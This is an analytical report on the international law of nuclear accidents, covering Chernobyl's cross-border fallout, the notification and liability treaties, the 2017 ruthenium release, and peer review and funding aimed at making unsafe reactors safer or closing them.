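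UNSCEAR refuses to calculate a death toll for people who received low doses, because it considers the uncertainty unacceptable. Other groups' projections put the possible increase in cancer deaths at 3 per cent in the most affected parts of the former Soviet Union and 0.01 per cent among the 500 million people in the rest of Europe. If a fifth of those 500 million would have died of cancer anyway, a 0.01 per cent increase is about 10,000 more deaths, though the true figure could easily be ten times smaller, or zero.

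Nobody could identify the people abroad whose cancers Chernobyl caused, because a cancer caused by radiation looks like any other. Even 10,000 extra deaths among 100 million people would not show up in national statistics. Foreign governments could therefore complain about contaminated fields and public fear, but they could not name any victims. This may be one reason the accident seemed more local than the collective dose suggests.

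### How much depended on Soviet borders

The Soviet Union was the largest country in the world, which greatly increased the share of the fallout that landed within its borders. Chernobyl is about 20 kilometres from Belarus, which received 40 per cent of the caesium that fell on Soviet territory. Ukraine received 24 per cent, or roughly a ninth of all the caesium the reactor released.

If Ukraine had been independent in 1986, with its own national regulator, the same accident in the same weather would have left it with about 11 per cent of the caesium and 25 per cent of the public's collective dose. Even with Ukrainian clean-up workers included, its share of the collective dose would have been only 31 per cent. Most of the thyroid dose would also have fallen abroad, and Belarus would have had to evacuate 25,000 people because of a foreign reactor.

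The claim that nuclear accidents mostly harm the country where they happen was roughly true of the Soviet Union, but it has a serious problem. A small state with a reactor near its border could cause a similar accident and bear less than half of the harm, at least as measured by dose.

Geography limited how much of Fukushima's harm fell abroad. When three reactors melted down in 2011, they released between 12 and 41 petabecquerels of caesium-137, according to *Cesium in Biology, Pancreatic Cancer, and Controversy in High and Low Radiation*, or between a seventh and a half of Chernobyl's release. Japan has no land borders, and the wind carried most of the fallout over the Pacific. Nearly all the evacuation and contaminated land was in Japan. The accident fits the defence of national control far better than Chernobyl does, but largely because it happened on the coast of an island.

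### Costs abroad

Economic damage did not closely follow the radiation dose. Malone collected some of the first estimates from the press. A European Community ban on food imports cost Poland a million dollars in May 1986 alone. Austrian farmers asked their government for nearly 5.5 million dollars, Italian farmers claimed to be losing 3.3 million a day, and the West German government thought its damages might run into billions. Several of these figures came from people seeking compensation, and none includes later costs, so they show only that the losses were real and widespread. The Soviet Union paid none of the claims.

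British sheep farmers had one of the longest-lasting problems. The average Briton received about 0.05 millisieverts from the accident in twenty years, roughly a twenty-fifth of the average in the three Soviet republics. But upland soils are often peaty and contain little of the clay that binds caesium tightly, so grass can keep absorbing it and passing it to grazing animals. In June 1986 farmers in northern England were already seeking compensation for lambs they could not sell. Britain did not lift the last of its restrictions on sheep until 2012.

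The Soviet Union and its successor states undoubtedly paid far more than other countries. They had to resettle a third of a million people, decontaminate whole settlements and feed livestock on clean fodder. Their share of the financial cost was probably well above their 61 per cent share of the collective dose, although no common set of accounts exists from which to calculate it.

### What a diverted bomb could do

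The other half of the defence, that diversion threatens every state, is an exaggeration if taken literally. A state that moves eight kilograms of plutonium from a store to a secret workshop injures nobody by doing so. For the whole world to suffer, the state must build a weapon, its rivals must respond by arming or attacking, somebody must use a nuclear weapon, and the war must grow large enough to affect countries that took no part in it.

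In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Pakistan had started work on a bomb after losing a war to India in 1971, and it stepped up its efforts after the Indian test. Both countries tested weapons in 1998, and they have fought each other several times since, most recently in 2025. This diversion helped produce a nuclear rivalry that has lasted for decades, but neither country has used a nuclear weapon in war.

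If one of them did, and only once, the direct harm would be local, since a single bomb would destroy a single city. Unlike the site of a reactor accident, though, that city would probably be in another country.

Worldwide harm would require many bombs. Climate scientists led by Lili Xia of Rutgers University estimated in 2022 how many people could starve if smoke from burning Indian and Pakistani cities rose into the stratosphere, dimmed the sun and ruined harvests. In their smallest scenario, with a hundred Hiroshima-sized bombs, about 250 million people around the world could starve within two years. In their largest scenario for a war between the two countries, more than two billion could.

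These estimates depend on how much smoke reaches the stratosphere, which scientists dispute. Below that height, rain washes soot out within weeks. In 2018, researchers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a war with a hundred such bombs and found that most of the soot stayed low and had little effect on the world's climate. Scientists from the Rutgers group objected that the researchers had modelled a suburb with too little in it to burn. The famine figures also assume that countries stop trading food, which is plausible in a panic but far from certain.

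As a rough comparison, if the smallest war would starve 250 million people and an accident like Chernobyl causes 10,000 cancer deaths abroad, a diversion with a 1 in 25,000 chance of leading to that war does as much expected harm to foreigners as the accident. If the smoke has no effect on the climate but the bombs kill ten million people in the rival country, the chance would have to be 25 times as high, or 1 in 1,000. Nobody knows the actual probability, but for a state with a hostile neighbour either figure seems low enough to worry about.

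Governments therefore had good reason to fear diversion more than reactor accidents, mainly because its worst outcome was far worse. But the contrast was much less sharp than the usual defence of the boundary suggests. Almost all the countable deaths and evacuations from Chernobyl were Soviet, but perhaps two-fifths of the radiation dose went to people whose governments had no say in how the reactor was run.

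## Warning, assistance and compensation after a nuclear accident

In April 1986 no general treaty required the Soviet Union to warn the countries in the path of Chernobyl's fallout or to compensate them for their losses. Governments agreed on treaties about warning and emergency assistance within five months of the accident. They did not finish revising the rules on compensation until 2004, and two years later most of the large nuclear states had still not accepted the new rules.

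### The duty to warn

In 1985 the IAEA published voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents to other countries. In September 1986 its members replaced them with a binding treaty, the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, which came into force a month later. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's page on the convention's status lists 136 parties, including Russia, Japan and four international organisations. North Korea, which has a reactor at Yongbyon, is not a party.

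The duty to warn applies to accidents at any nuclear reactor "wherever located", at fuel and waste plants, and during the transport or storage of nuclear fuel. It also covers radioactive sources used in medicine, industry and farming, and the radioactive power supplies of spacecraft. The duty arises when a release has occurred or is likely, and has crossed or may cross a border in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". A government whose reactor is melting inside an intact building must therefore send the warning if a release is likely and might reach a neighbour, without waiting to see whether the building holds.

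The treaty does not define "radiological safety significance" by any dose or amount of radioactivity, and it appoints nobody to judge it. In practice the government of the country where the accident happened decides, at least at first, because nobody else knows about it. Leaving the threshold undefined has some merit. With no threshold at all, governments would have to report every minor leak, and a fixed number would be hard to apply in the first hours, when nobody knows how much radioactivity has escaped. But it also lets a government with strong reasons to keep an accident quiet decide whether it has to announce it.

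A state that suspects a breach can ask for negotiations and, after a year, take the dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice. Any state can opt out of both arbitration and the court when it joins the treaty. The IAEA passes on warnings, but the treaty gives it no power to investigate unreported accidents.

The government must first notify the IAEA and every state that the accident may physically affect "forthwith", giving the nature of the accident, the time and, where appropriate, the exact place. It must then promptly send whatever it knows about the cause, the composition and height of the release, the weather, the radiation readings and its own protective measures. Neighbours need most of this to make their own forecasts. Meteorologists can use the height of the release and the wind to estimate where the plume will be the next day, and doctors can tell from the mix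 of isotopes whether iodine tablets would help. If an affected state has further questions, the government must answer promptly, but only "as far as is reasonably practicable".

For accidents involving nuclear weapons or weapons tests, states "may" send a warning but do not have to. The lawyer Berthold Moser, whose commentary appears in the volume by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, finds the lack of a duty regrettable and attributes it to the nuclear-armed states' refusal to accept international rules for their military sector. India complained about the gap when it signed. Moser still reads the exception as narrow, because he takes the duty to warn to cover any reactor, civil or military, fixed or mobile. It would therefore apply to a nuclear submarine's reactor but not to its warheads.

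An accident in August 2019 came close to that dividing line. An explosion at Nyonoksa, a Russian military test site, killed at least five scientists from Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, during the recovery of a test version of the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. According to *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026), the Russian weather service announced that it had detected short-lived fission products and later deleted the statement. Over the following week, Russian stations in the global network for detecting nuclear tests went offline along the plume's expected path.

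If the missile's engine was a reactor, as the fission products suggest, and the release could have mattered abroad, Moser's reading would place the accident under the compulsory rule. Norway measured a rise in radioactive iodine but found no other fission products, so outsiders had too little evidence to settle the question.

### Asking for help

The Convention on Assistance, which governments adopted on the same day, lets a state ask other states or the IAEA for help in a nuclear accident or other radiological emergency, even if it began outside that state's territory. A neighbouring country under the plume could, for example, ask for doctors or monitoring equipment. States that receive a request must promptly say whether they can help and how much, but they may refuse. Help can include temporarily taking in patients or evacuees.

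Many of the other provisions address reasons a government might hesitate to send its people into a contaminated area. The state that asked for help normally directs the work on its own territory. It must give the people sent to help immunity from arrest and lawsuits, and handle claims for any property they accidentally damage. Help is free unless the two governments agree otherwise. Moser finds it unclear whether a "radiological emergency" includes the effects of nuclear weapons, so a neutral country in the path of wartime fallout might not be able to use the treaty.

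The IAEA runs a round-the-clock centre that handles warnings and requests for help. But nobody can send help under the treaty until a government asks for it, and a government hiding an accident is unlikely to ask.

### Chernobyl, Fukushima and the ruthenium cloud

The Chernobyl reactor exploded early on a Saturday morning. On Monday a worker at a Swedish nuclear power station walked past a radiation detector and set off the alarm, as Malone recounts. The Swedes first checked their own plant, then found unusually high readings all over the country. That evening, more than two and a half days after the explosion, the Soviet government announced the accident in a few sentences.

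This delay mattered because iodine tablets work best when people take them shortly before exposure or within hours of it. With a prompt Soviet warning, Poland could have handed out its tablets up to three days earlier.

Whether the silence was unlawful in 1986 is debatable. In the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Probably Not Required to Pay Damages, Law Experts Say*, published in the weeks after the accident, the law professor Edith Brown Weiss argued that states already had a general duty to give timely and adequate notice. She relied on a 1949 case in which the International Court of Justice held Albania liable for failing to warn two British warships of a minefield in its waters. The new treaty removed any doubt, since Chernobyl would plainly have met all its conditions, but embarrassment and confusion still make officials slow to report.

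In 2011 Japan informed the IAEA of the emergency at Fukushima on the day of the earthquake. Three weeks later the plant's operator, TEPCO, began discharging more than 10,000 tonnes of mildly radioactive water into the sea to make room for much more dangerous water. South Korea complained that it had received no advance warning. The Japanese government replied that the treaty did not require a warning because the discharge would do no significant harm abroad. Japan may well have been right about the danger, but it had decided for itself whether it had to warn other countries.

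Other countries could detect Fukushima's fallout. In Milan, Clemenza, Fiorini and colleagues recorded at most 400 millionths of a becquerel of iodine-131 per cubic metre of air, using equipment that could detect amounts two thousand times smaller (*Measurement of airborne 131I, 134Cs, and 137Cs nuclides*, 2011). Modern detectors are so sensitive that a government could hardly hide a release big enough to hurt people abroad. But they react only once the material has arrived, and a warning is meant to give people time before then.

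The treaty was tested in late September 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a product of nuclear fission that is not normally present in the air. *Ruthenium 106 in the ambient air in France*, by the French nuclear safety authority (ASN), reports detections in at least fourteen European countries, with a peak of 0.15 becquerels per cubic metre in Romania. A damaged reactor would also have released many other isotopes, so the source had to be something else.

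Scientists at IRSN, the French radiation protection institute, worked backwards from the readings and the weather. Their *Detection of Ruthenium-106 in France and in Europe* (2017) puts the most plausible source between the Volga and the Urals and the release at 100 to 300 terabecquerels (0.1 to 0.3 petabecquerels). The amounts that reached the rest of Europe were harmless, but if the same accident had happened in France, the authorities would have had to protect people within a few kilometres of the site, and some food would have exceeded legal limits for a few tens of kilometres.

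The suspected area contains Mayak, a large Rosatom plant that reprocesses spent nuclear fuel. The IAEA asked 43 member states in the region whether an accident had occurred, and none reported one. According to NEI Magazine, the IAEA said it could not draw conclusions about the location unless the state of origin identified itself. The IAEA's list of measurements included only two from Russia, and the one from Yekaterinburg, in the Urals, showed no ruthenium.

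In November the Russian weather service disclosed much higher readings. The Moscow Times' *Russia Denies It Is the Source of Radioactive Cloud Over Europe* (2017) puts the highest at 986 times the norm, at the Mayak site. Rosatom still denied any accident there, and argued in *FSUE Mayak Production Association is not the source of the exceeded content* that the possible dose was 20,000 times below the annual limit.

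A Russian research institute then set up an international commission. IRSN's *Detection in October 2017 of Ruthenium 106 in France and in Europe* (2018) reports that IRSN and the commission agreed on the scale of the release and on its likely cause, an incident during the treatment of spent fuel, but could not establish where it had happened. The Russian regulator maintained that its inspections had found no incident at Mayak. European regulators asked to take measurements on site but received no positive answer, according to *2017: Release of Ruthenium-106* by ENSREG, their joint group.

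Better evidence came from an air filter in Vienna. Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020), in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, compared the stable forms of ruthenium on the filter with those in different kinds of spent fuel. The closest match was fuel at the end of its useful life from a Russian-designed power reactor. Mayak routinely reprocesses such fuel. Fuel from making weapons plutonium did not fit. The researchers think the plant may have processed the fuel after about two years of cooling, instead of the usual three, possibly to make a very compact radioactive source for a physics experiment in Italy. If they are right, other reprocessing plants could have learned something useful from the accident, but no state has acknowledged that it happened.

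It is hard to say whether Russia broke the treaty, even assuming that the ruthenium came from Mayak. The treaty covers reprocessing plants, but Russia could have argued, citing European authorities, that the release never mattered to safety abroad. However, the duty to warn depends on what may happen. Operators who had just lost that much ruthenium could not have been sure in the first hours that only traces would reach other countries, so the duty probably arose at once. Russia never had to make its argument, because it denied that there had been a release.

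### Why nobody made the Soviet Union pay

The Soviet Union belonged to no nuclear liability treaty, and it refused to compensate foreigners. Julia Schwartz, then head of legal affairs at the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, adds in the agency's volume with the IAEA that the country had no special compensation law for its own citizens either. Soviet citizens had to rely on their government's goodwill, and foreign victims on the goodwill of their own governments or on ordinary law.

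Foreign governments did have a legal argument. The leading case concerned a Canadian smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes had damaged forests in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal ruled that a country may not let fumes from its territory seriously injure another country, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. Malone considered the Soviet Union "certainly responsible" under international law. Phillip Trimble, a law professor interviewed by the Los Angeles Times, disagreed, arguing that countries had been held responsible for cross-border pollution only under specific treaties.

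Malone seems to have the stronger argument on Chernobyl. Lawyers disputed whether a state must pay for damage from a very dangerous activity even if nobody was at fault, and when it is responsible for a private company's actions. Neither question mattered much here, because the Soviet state ran the plant and admitted that its operators had been negligent. Proving the losses would have been harder. Nobody could trace a particular cancer abroad to the accident, and many farmers had lost money because they could not sell their produce, a purely economic loss that international law did not ordinarily compensate.

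The larger problem was finding a court to hear a claim. The Soviet Union had never accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Canada had gone to arbitration over the smelter only because it had agreed to by treaty. Even a state that won a judgment would have needed enforcement by the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. An Italian farmer sued in an Italian court for 730 dollars, and the state of Oregon announced that it would bill Moscow 73,000 dollars for radiation tests. Such claims faced the rule that one country's courts generally cannot try another country's government.

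Governments also had their own reasons for not pressing claims. Britain considered a claim but hesitated, because Scandinavian countries might have used it as a precedent for claims over British acid rain. Swedish officials studied whether they could sue and thought it unlikely. West Germany, which had to compensate its farmers under its own law, demanded payment from Moscow but did not get it. States with reactors must also have realised that they might face similar claims after an accident of their own.

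The Soviet Union did pay for a much smaller nuclear accident. In 1978 one of its satellites, Cosmos 954, scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Both countries belonged to a 1972 treaty on damage from space objects, and Moscow later paid Canada 3 million dollars, half of what Canada had asked for. A government can also pay without admitting liability, as the United States did when it gave Japan 2 million dollars after fallout from a 1954 hydrogen bomb test hit a Japanese fishing boat. Moscow could have done the same after Chernobyl.

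### What the liability treaties changed

Western European states adopted a treaty on nuclear liability, the Paris Convention, in 1960. The Vienna Convention of 1963 was open to all states. Both make it easier for victims to win a case. Under ordinary law, a farmer with contaminated fields might have to prove which of the operator, the designer or the maker of a valve was to blame. Under the treaties, the operator alone is liable, whoever was at fault, and the farmer need only prove that the accident caused the loss. The operator must carry insurance, and the courts of the country where the accident happened hear all claims, without discriminating against foreigners.

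In return, the treaties allow a cap on what the operator pays and a time limit on claims. Governments wanted a nuclear industry, but investors and suppliers would not commit themselves if one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers refused to cover unlimited sums.

Even if the Soviet Union had joined the Vienna Convention, foreign victims would have had only a small chance of payment. The Vienna and Paris Conventions each covered damage only in their own member states. Sweden, West Germany and Britain belonged to the Paris Convention, so their farmers could not have claimed. Victims in the few Vienna states would have had to go to a Soviet court and share a sum that could have been as low as 5 million dollars at the 1963 gold value. They would also have had to sue within ten years, but doctors were still finding thyroid cancers from the accident much later.

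The Joint Protocol of 1988 connected the Paris and Vienna conventions. If both countries have joined it, a victim in a Paris state can claim against an operator in a Vienna state, and vice versa. But the protocol added no money. Šoljan (1998), in *Modernization of the International Regime of Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage*, points out that this made it less attractive, because the same small sum would have to cover more victims. By 2006, eighteen central and eastern European countries had joined the Vienna Convention, but only eleven of them had joined the protocol.

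After Chernobyl, several governments wanted to make states themselves liable, since no operator could pay for an accident on that scale. In 1988 a draft resolution at the IAEA called for work on "international liability". Other delegates feared that this would distract from improving the existing treaties, and the final text referred only to liability for damage from a nuclear accident. An IAEA committee then negotiated for seven years. It kept liability with the operator but allowed public money to top up the operator's payments.

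Two agreements resulted in 1997. One revised the Vienna Convention, raising the minimum sum to 300 million special drawing rights, an International Monetary Fund accounting unit worth about 1.4 dollars each. It gave people 30 years to claim for injury or death. It also extended cover to victims in most countries outside the treaty and, as far as national law allows, to environmental restoration and more kinds of economic loss. But by 2006 only Argentina, Belarus, Latvia, Morocco and Romania had ratified it. Of these, only Argentina and Romania had nuclear power, and both had few reactors.

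The other 1997 agreement, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, comes closest to dealing with harm across borders. The state where the accident happens must ensure that 300 million special drawing rights are available. If that is not enough, all member states pay into a common fund, mostly according to the size of their reactors. A reactor with a heat output of 3,000 megawatts adds 900,000 special drawing rights, or about 1.3 million dollars, to its country's contribution. Half of the fund is open to all victims, and half is only for victims outside the country where the accident happened. Several nuclear states objected that this discriminated against their own citizens.

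This treaty did not come into force until 2015. The United States and Japan belong to it. Britain had not yet joined in June 2025, when its government presented the text to Parliament as the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2025). Britain already belongs to the Paris Convention and to the Brussels Convention, which adds public money to the compensation available under the Paris Convention. Joining a second shared fund would give British victims another source of compensation and oblige British taxpayers to contribute after accidents in other member states. Britain could not use the Brussels money for these contributions unless every other Brussels member joined too.

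### How far the money would go

Of the treaties, the Paris and Brussels Conventions together now provide the most compensation, at 1.5 billion euros per accident since amendments to both came into force in 2022. In 2023 the Japanese government estimated that Fukushima would cost 23.4 trillion yen, or very roughly 150 billion dollars, including compensation, decontamination and dismantling the plant. Schwartz estimates that Chernobyl cost hundreds of billions of dollars over twenty years. For an accident costing 150 billion dollars, the treaties would provide the following.

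| Treaty | Money for all victims | Share of a $150 billion accident |
|---|---|---|
| Revised Vienna Convention (minimum) | about $420 million | 0.3% |
| Supplementary Compensation, if all major nuclear states joined | about $840 million | 0.6% |
| Revised Paris and Brussels Conventions | about $1.7 billion | 1.1% |

Some countries go beyond these figures. In the United States, reactor owners must contribute to a common pool of about 16 billion dollars. Japan puts no limit on an operator's liability, but this does not help victims much once the operator has run out of money. TEPCO could not have paid for the Fukushima accident from its own resources and needed enormous government support.

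In *Who Pays?*, Suttenberg (2016), a lawyer at the American nuclear regulator, finds the treaties workable as long as environmental damage abroad stays below about a billion dollars, and increasingly untenable above that. Suttenberg gives the example of a French reactor contaminating the Black Forest. A French court would decide which clean-up measures in Germany were reasonable enough to compensate. Once the operator's money ran out, Germany could pay the rest itself or bring a claim against the French state. Suttenberg thinks Germany ought to win, but only after years of complicated litigation.

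These limits matter for the victims and for the argument that national regulators have enough incentive to prevent accidents. If the state that regulates a reactor had to pay for all the damage an accident caused abroad, it would have as much financial reason to prevent one as if all the damage were at home. Full compensation could therefore make that argument hold, even for a small country with a reactor near its border.

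Actual compensation is far too small for that. If an accident did 90 billion dollars of damage at home and 60 billion abroad, and the operator paid the revised Vienna minimum, divided in proportion to losses, foreign victims would get about 170 million dollars. That would raise the home country's share of the total cost from 60 per cent to about 60.1. Much higher limits would help, but nobody sells insurance for hundreds of billions of dollars, and a poor country with a reactor could not pay such a sum.

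### What has to survive the accident

Even with unlimited money and perfectly honest governments, these treaties would work only for some kinds of disaster. A warning is useful if it arrives early enough for people to do something that reduces the harm. Chernobyl's fallout took about two days to reach Sweden, and people further away still had time to keep cows indoors or hand out iodine tablets. Assistance depends on other countries having doctors and equipment to spare.

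Compensation also requires somebody alive to claim it, a working court, a liable party that still has money, and a loss that money can at least partly repair. A payment can cover a farmer's unsold lambs or the treatment of a thyroid cancer. It cannot compensate someone who died, though it can support their family.

Reactor accidents have met most of these conditions because their effects weaken with distance and, for some isotopes, quite quickly with time. Even after Chernobyl, nearly all of Europe's hospitals, courts and treasuries kept working. Treaties like these would be much less useful against an AI failure that reached every country within hours, or one that nobody could recover from.

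## Peer review and outside money to prevent the next nuclear accident

The treaties on warning, assistance and compensation apply once a reactor has failed or is about to. Governments have also tried to make other countries' reactors less likely to fail, while leaving licensing to national regulators. They sometimes examine and comment on one another's safety work (peer review), and sometimes offer money or European Union membership in return for repairs or closure. Peer review has covered nearly every nuclear power plant in the world, but the most dangerous reactors closed early only where outsiders offered something valuable in return.

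### One review under the Convention on Nuclear Safety

Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, and it came into force in October 1996. It now has 98 parties, including every country with a working nuclear power plant except Iran. The convention covers only land-based civil power plants (Centre for International Law, *1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety*, 1994), which leaves out research reactors and Russia's floating power station in the Arctic. Each government promises to license and inspect its plants, to keep its regulator separate from anyone who promotes nuclear energy, and to assess every plant throughout its life.

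The parties review one another about every three years, most recently in a cycle that ended in April 2026. By September 2025, each government had to submit a national report on how it meets its obligations. The American one, NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), came from the regulator and a body that the plant operators run. Governments then had until mid-December to send one another written questions and until mid-March to answer them. According to the *Summary Report* (2026) of the Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, they asked 5,481 questions, and 79 were never answered.

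In April the delegates met in Vienna for two weeks. They spent the first week in seven groups, each of which included countries with large nuclear programmes, small ones and none. Delegations presented their reports, took more questions, and agreed with their groups on lists of strengths, suggestions and "challenges". The groups identified 164 challenges, about two for each of the 79 parties that presented. In the second week all the delegations negotiated a summary report and adopted it by consensus.

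France received more than 240 written questions, according to the French regulator ASNR's *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). France's group praised ten aspects of its work and raised two issues. The regulator would have to review several applications for new reactors at once and take a position on running old ones beyond 60 years. Both are real problems, but the regulator surely knew about them already.

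The only challenge identified for Switzerland was a possible future shortage of experts. In ENSI's *CNS Review Meeting 2026* (2026), the head of the Swiss regulator used this finding to argue for continued investment in expertise. The most practical benefit of peer review may be that it gives regulators outside support when they ask their governments for money. This also fits the original purpose of the process. Jankowitsch and Flakus, who were IAEA staff members, wrote in *International convention on nuclear safety* that it should trigger "a learning and self-educating mechanism", and that the formal meeting would not review national programmes in detail.

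Eleven parties did not attend in 2026, thirteen filed no report, and 33 asked no written questions. None of the thirteen has nuclear power, so every party with a plant reported on it. The lack of questions is a bigger weakness. Of the 33 parties that asked none, only Mexico has a working power reactor. Countries without reactors, like the three that wanted real enforcement in 1993, have the most to gain from asking hard questions, but many probably lack the experts to write them.

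### A duty to close unsafe plants

Article 6 of the convention requires a country that joins to review the safety of its existing plants as soon as possible and urgently make "all reasonably practicable improvements". If it cannot upgrade a plant sufficiently, "plans should be implemented to shut down" the plant as soon as practically possible. In choosing the date, it may consider "the whole energy context", the alternatives and the social and economic effects.

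The government that owns or licenses the plant decides what is practicable and whether it has an alternative. Lithuania depended heavily on its two Chernobyl-type reactors and could have cited its energy needs to delay closing them for decades. The convention provides no inspectors or penalties. If two parties disagree about what it requires, they must consult each other at a meeting, and neither can take the other to court under the convention.

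Japan showed how little peer review under the Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS) might achieve. In *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards*, Hibbs (2015) notes that Japan declared in its 2010 report that "Japan has ensured implementation of the CNS". The Fukushima accident happened the following March. Hibbs concludes that Japan had apparently not followed the convention's rules on siting plants or on the independence of the regulator. It was publicly known that Japan's regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, but Japan did not create an independent one until 2012. Hibbs thinks the convention may well have raised standards around the world, though nobody can measure by how much.

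The consensus rule also limits what the parties can publish. Their 2026 summary recorded that "one Contracting Party" could only partly meet its obligations because it had lost control of an installation in an armed conflict. The party was Ukraine and the installation was the Zaporizhzhia plant, which Russian forces have occupied since 2022. The UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) said outright that the Russian presence was preventing Ukraine's authorities from regulating the plant.

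The parties had argued over the same subject in 2023. In the *Joint Like-Minded Statement at the Joint Eighth and Ninth Review Meeting* (2023), published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), a group of them regretted that the summary did not accurately reflect important discussions. The statement had 41 signatories, according to the UK government's *Ukraine* (2023). A summary that needs every party's approval will contain little that any of them strongly objects to.

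### The Swiss proposal after Fukushima

Soon after the Fukushima accident, Russia and Switzerland proposed making the IAEA's safety standards and expert reviews compulsory. Hibbs writes that China, India and the United States rejected this as an intrusion on their sovereignty. In December 2013 Switzerland made a narrower proposal, to add a paragraph to the convention. The paragraph, which the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015) reproduces, would have required states to ensure that new plants were designed to prevent accidents and to avoid releases "causing long-term off-site contamination". It would also have required them to apply these objectives to existing plants in order to identify and carry out "appropriate safety improvements".

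In spring 2014, two-thirds of the parties voting agreed to hold a diplomatic conference on the proposal. According to ENSI's *Switzerland achieves majority in favour of improving the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2014), all the parties accepted its content as a major lesson of Fukushima, but some resisted changing the treaty.

Dahl reported for Reuters, in *US, Europeans row over post-Fukushima nuclear safety step*, that the United States lobbied against the amendment and that Russia and Canada also signalled opposition. A senior American official compared the amendment to trying to "drop a Ferrari engine into a Volkswagen". Many older American reactors might have had to close if the treaty had required major rebuilding. European governments had long made owners upgrade their plants, when electricity monopolies could afford it. American owners faced more competition and relied on cheaper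 measures, which the industry and its regulator considered effective.

Each reactor manufacturer wanted to be sure that a new rule would not favour a competitor's design. Some designs keep a melted core inside the reactor vessel, while others catch it below the vessel.

Opponents also said an amendment would take too long. Three-quarters of the parties would have had to ratify it, and an amendment to another nuclear treaty, agreed in 2005, had not come into force ten years later. An American official quoted in Nasralla (2015), *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*, said ratification would distract from getting countries to participate fully in peer review. Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss regulator, replied that the opposition was mainly political and that many countries feared the cost of refitting old plants.

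The argument about delay seems weak, since governments could have issued a declaration immediately and ratified the amendment later. The cost argument is better, but the Swiss text would have required only "appropriate" improvements, leaving governments nearly as much discretion as they have under Article 6. Some governments may have objected less to the immediate cost than to any legal text that others could use to criticise their old reactors.

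The conference took place on 9 February 2015. The participants had agreed to proceed by consensus, so a few opponents could block the amendment even if most parties wanted it. The participants instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety. It asks states to design new plants to avoid releases that would require long-term protective measures, and to reassess existing plants regularly and make "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements in good time. World Nuclear News' *Regulators decide against convention change* notes that the declaration is not legally binding. France's regulator complained that it did not strengthen anyone's legal obligations.

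Rafael Grossi, the Argentine diplomat who chaired the conference and now heads the IAEA, had warned against a two-tier system in which only some states accepted the stricter rule. The declaration avoided that split. Governments now have to report on the improvements they plan for old plants, and other parties can ask about those plans, but each government still decides which improvements to make.

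### Operators who inspect one another

Plant operators have their own system of peer review. They founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in Moscow in 1989, in response to Chernobyl, and its members run nearly all the world's commercial nuclear power plants. About every four years, a team from other companies spends two or three weeks at each plant, watching and questioning the staff. These visitors see far more of a plant than delegates in Vienna, who mostly read reports.

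The team gives its findings to the operator in confidence, so staff can speak more freely, but people in neighboring countries cannot find out what the team saw. The association has no power to close a reactor and relies on pressure from other companies' executives. The equivalent American body also exerts financial pressure, because its ratings affect how much plant owners pay for insurance.

Operators have a strong financial reason to care about the safety of one another's plants, even those too far away to expose them to fallout. The IAEA's Hans Blix told the 1994 conference that an accident anywhere could damage public confidence in nuclear power as a whole. Germany closed eight reactors within months of the Fukushima accident, although hardly any of the fallout reached it, and the owners lost valuable plants.

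Peer review did not prevent the Fukushima accident, even though the plant's operator belonged to the World Association of Nuclear Operators. At that time, the association's reviewers focused on everyday operation and gave little attention to whether a plant's design could withstand a large tsunami. The association later added emergency preparedness and some aspects of design to its reviews, and made them more frequent.

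### Money for repairs

Expert advice had little effect on the most dangerous Soviet-designed reactors. In 1991 the IAEA found about a hundred safety defects, sixty of them very serious, in the oldest type of Soviet pressurised-water reactor. It also called for the immediate closure of every Chernobyl-type reactor, according to RFE/RL (2000). Nine years later, the only reactors of either type that had closed in eastern Europe were at Chernobyl. GAO reported in 1996 that a reactor in Armenia that had been out of service was running again.

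The G7 countries announced a programme of assistance in 1992, and the following year they set up a fund at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) to pay for urgent repairs. Reiserer's *The EBRD and nuclear safety* lists early repairs at plants in Bulgaria, Lithuania and Russia. In an April 2000 report, GAO calculated that donors had contributed about $1.9 billion to the wider programme by November 1999. The European Union gave the most, and the United States gave about $545 million.

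The money paid for control-room simulators, fire protection, better emergency instructions and stronger regulators. The American programme alone trained more than 6,000 plant staff. In 1999 experts from 32 countries and organisations agreed that safety had improved, most clearly in Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, and least in Russia. But the plants had only recently started keeping standard performance records, so nobody could calculate how much the risk had fallen. Ukraine's plants still had to replace about 2,000 wooden doors with metal fire doors.

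Donors wanted to make the worst reactors safer until they closed, but each repair made it easier to keep them open. GAO pointed this out in 1994. In May 1999 Russia's economy minister thanked the donors for helping to modernise the country's plants, including the reactors they wanted to shut. A month later the United States refused to replace a steam valve at one of the oldest reactors, because a new valve might extend its life. Such a refusal improves safety only if it brings closure nearer, and there was little sign of that in Russia.

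Attempts to tie repair grants to closure dates also failed. In 1993 Bulgaria accepted 28 million dollars and agreed to shut its four oldest reactors by 1998 if it had found replacement power by then. It had not found any, and it kept the reactors running. In 1994 Lithuania promised to shut one of its reactors by mid-1998 unless its own regulator granted a new licence, which the regulator did.

These grants were tiny compared with the cost of closing and replacing a reactor. In 1993 the World Bank and other institutions estimated that doing this for all the highest-risk reactors would cost about 21 billion dollars, or very roughly 800 million each. Bulgaria's grant was 7 million per reactor. An EBRD official told GAO that the bank's grants were too small to determine whether a country closed its plants.

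### What it took to close Chernobyl

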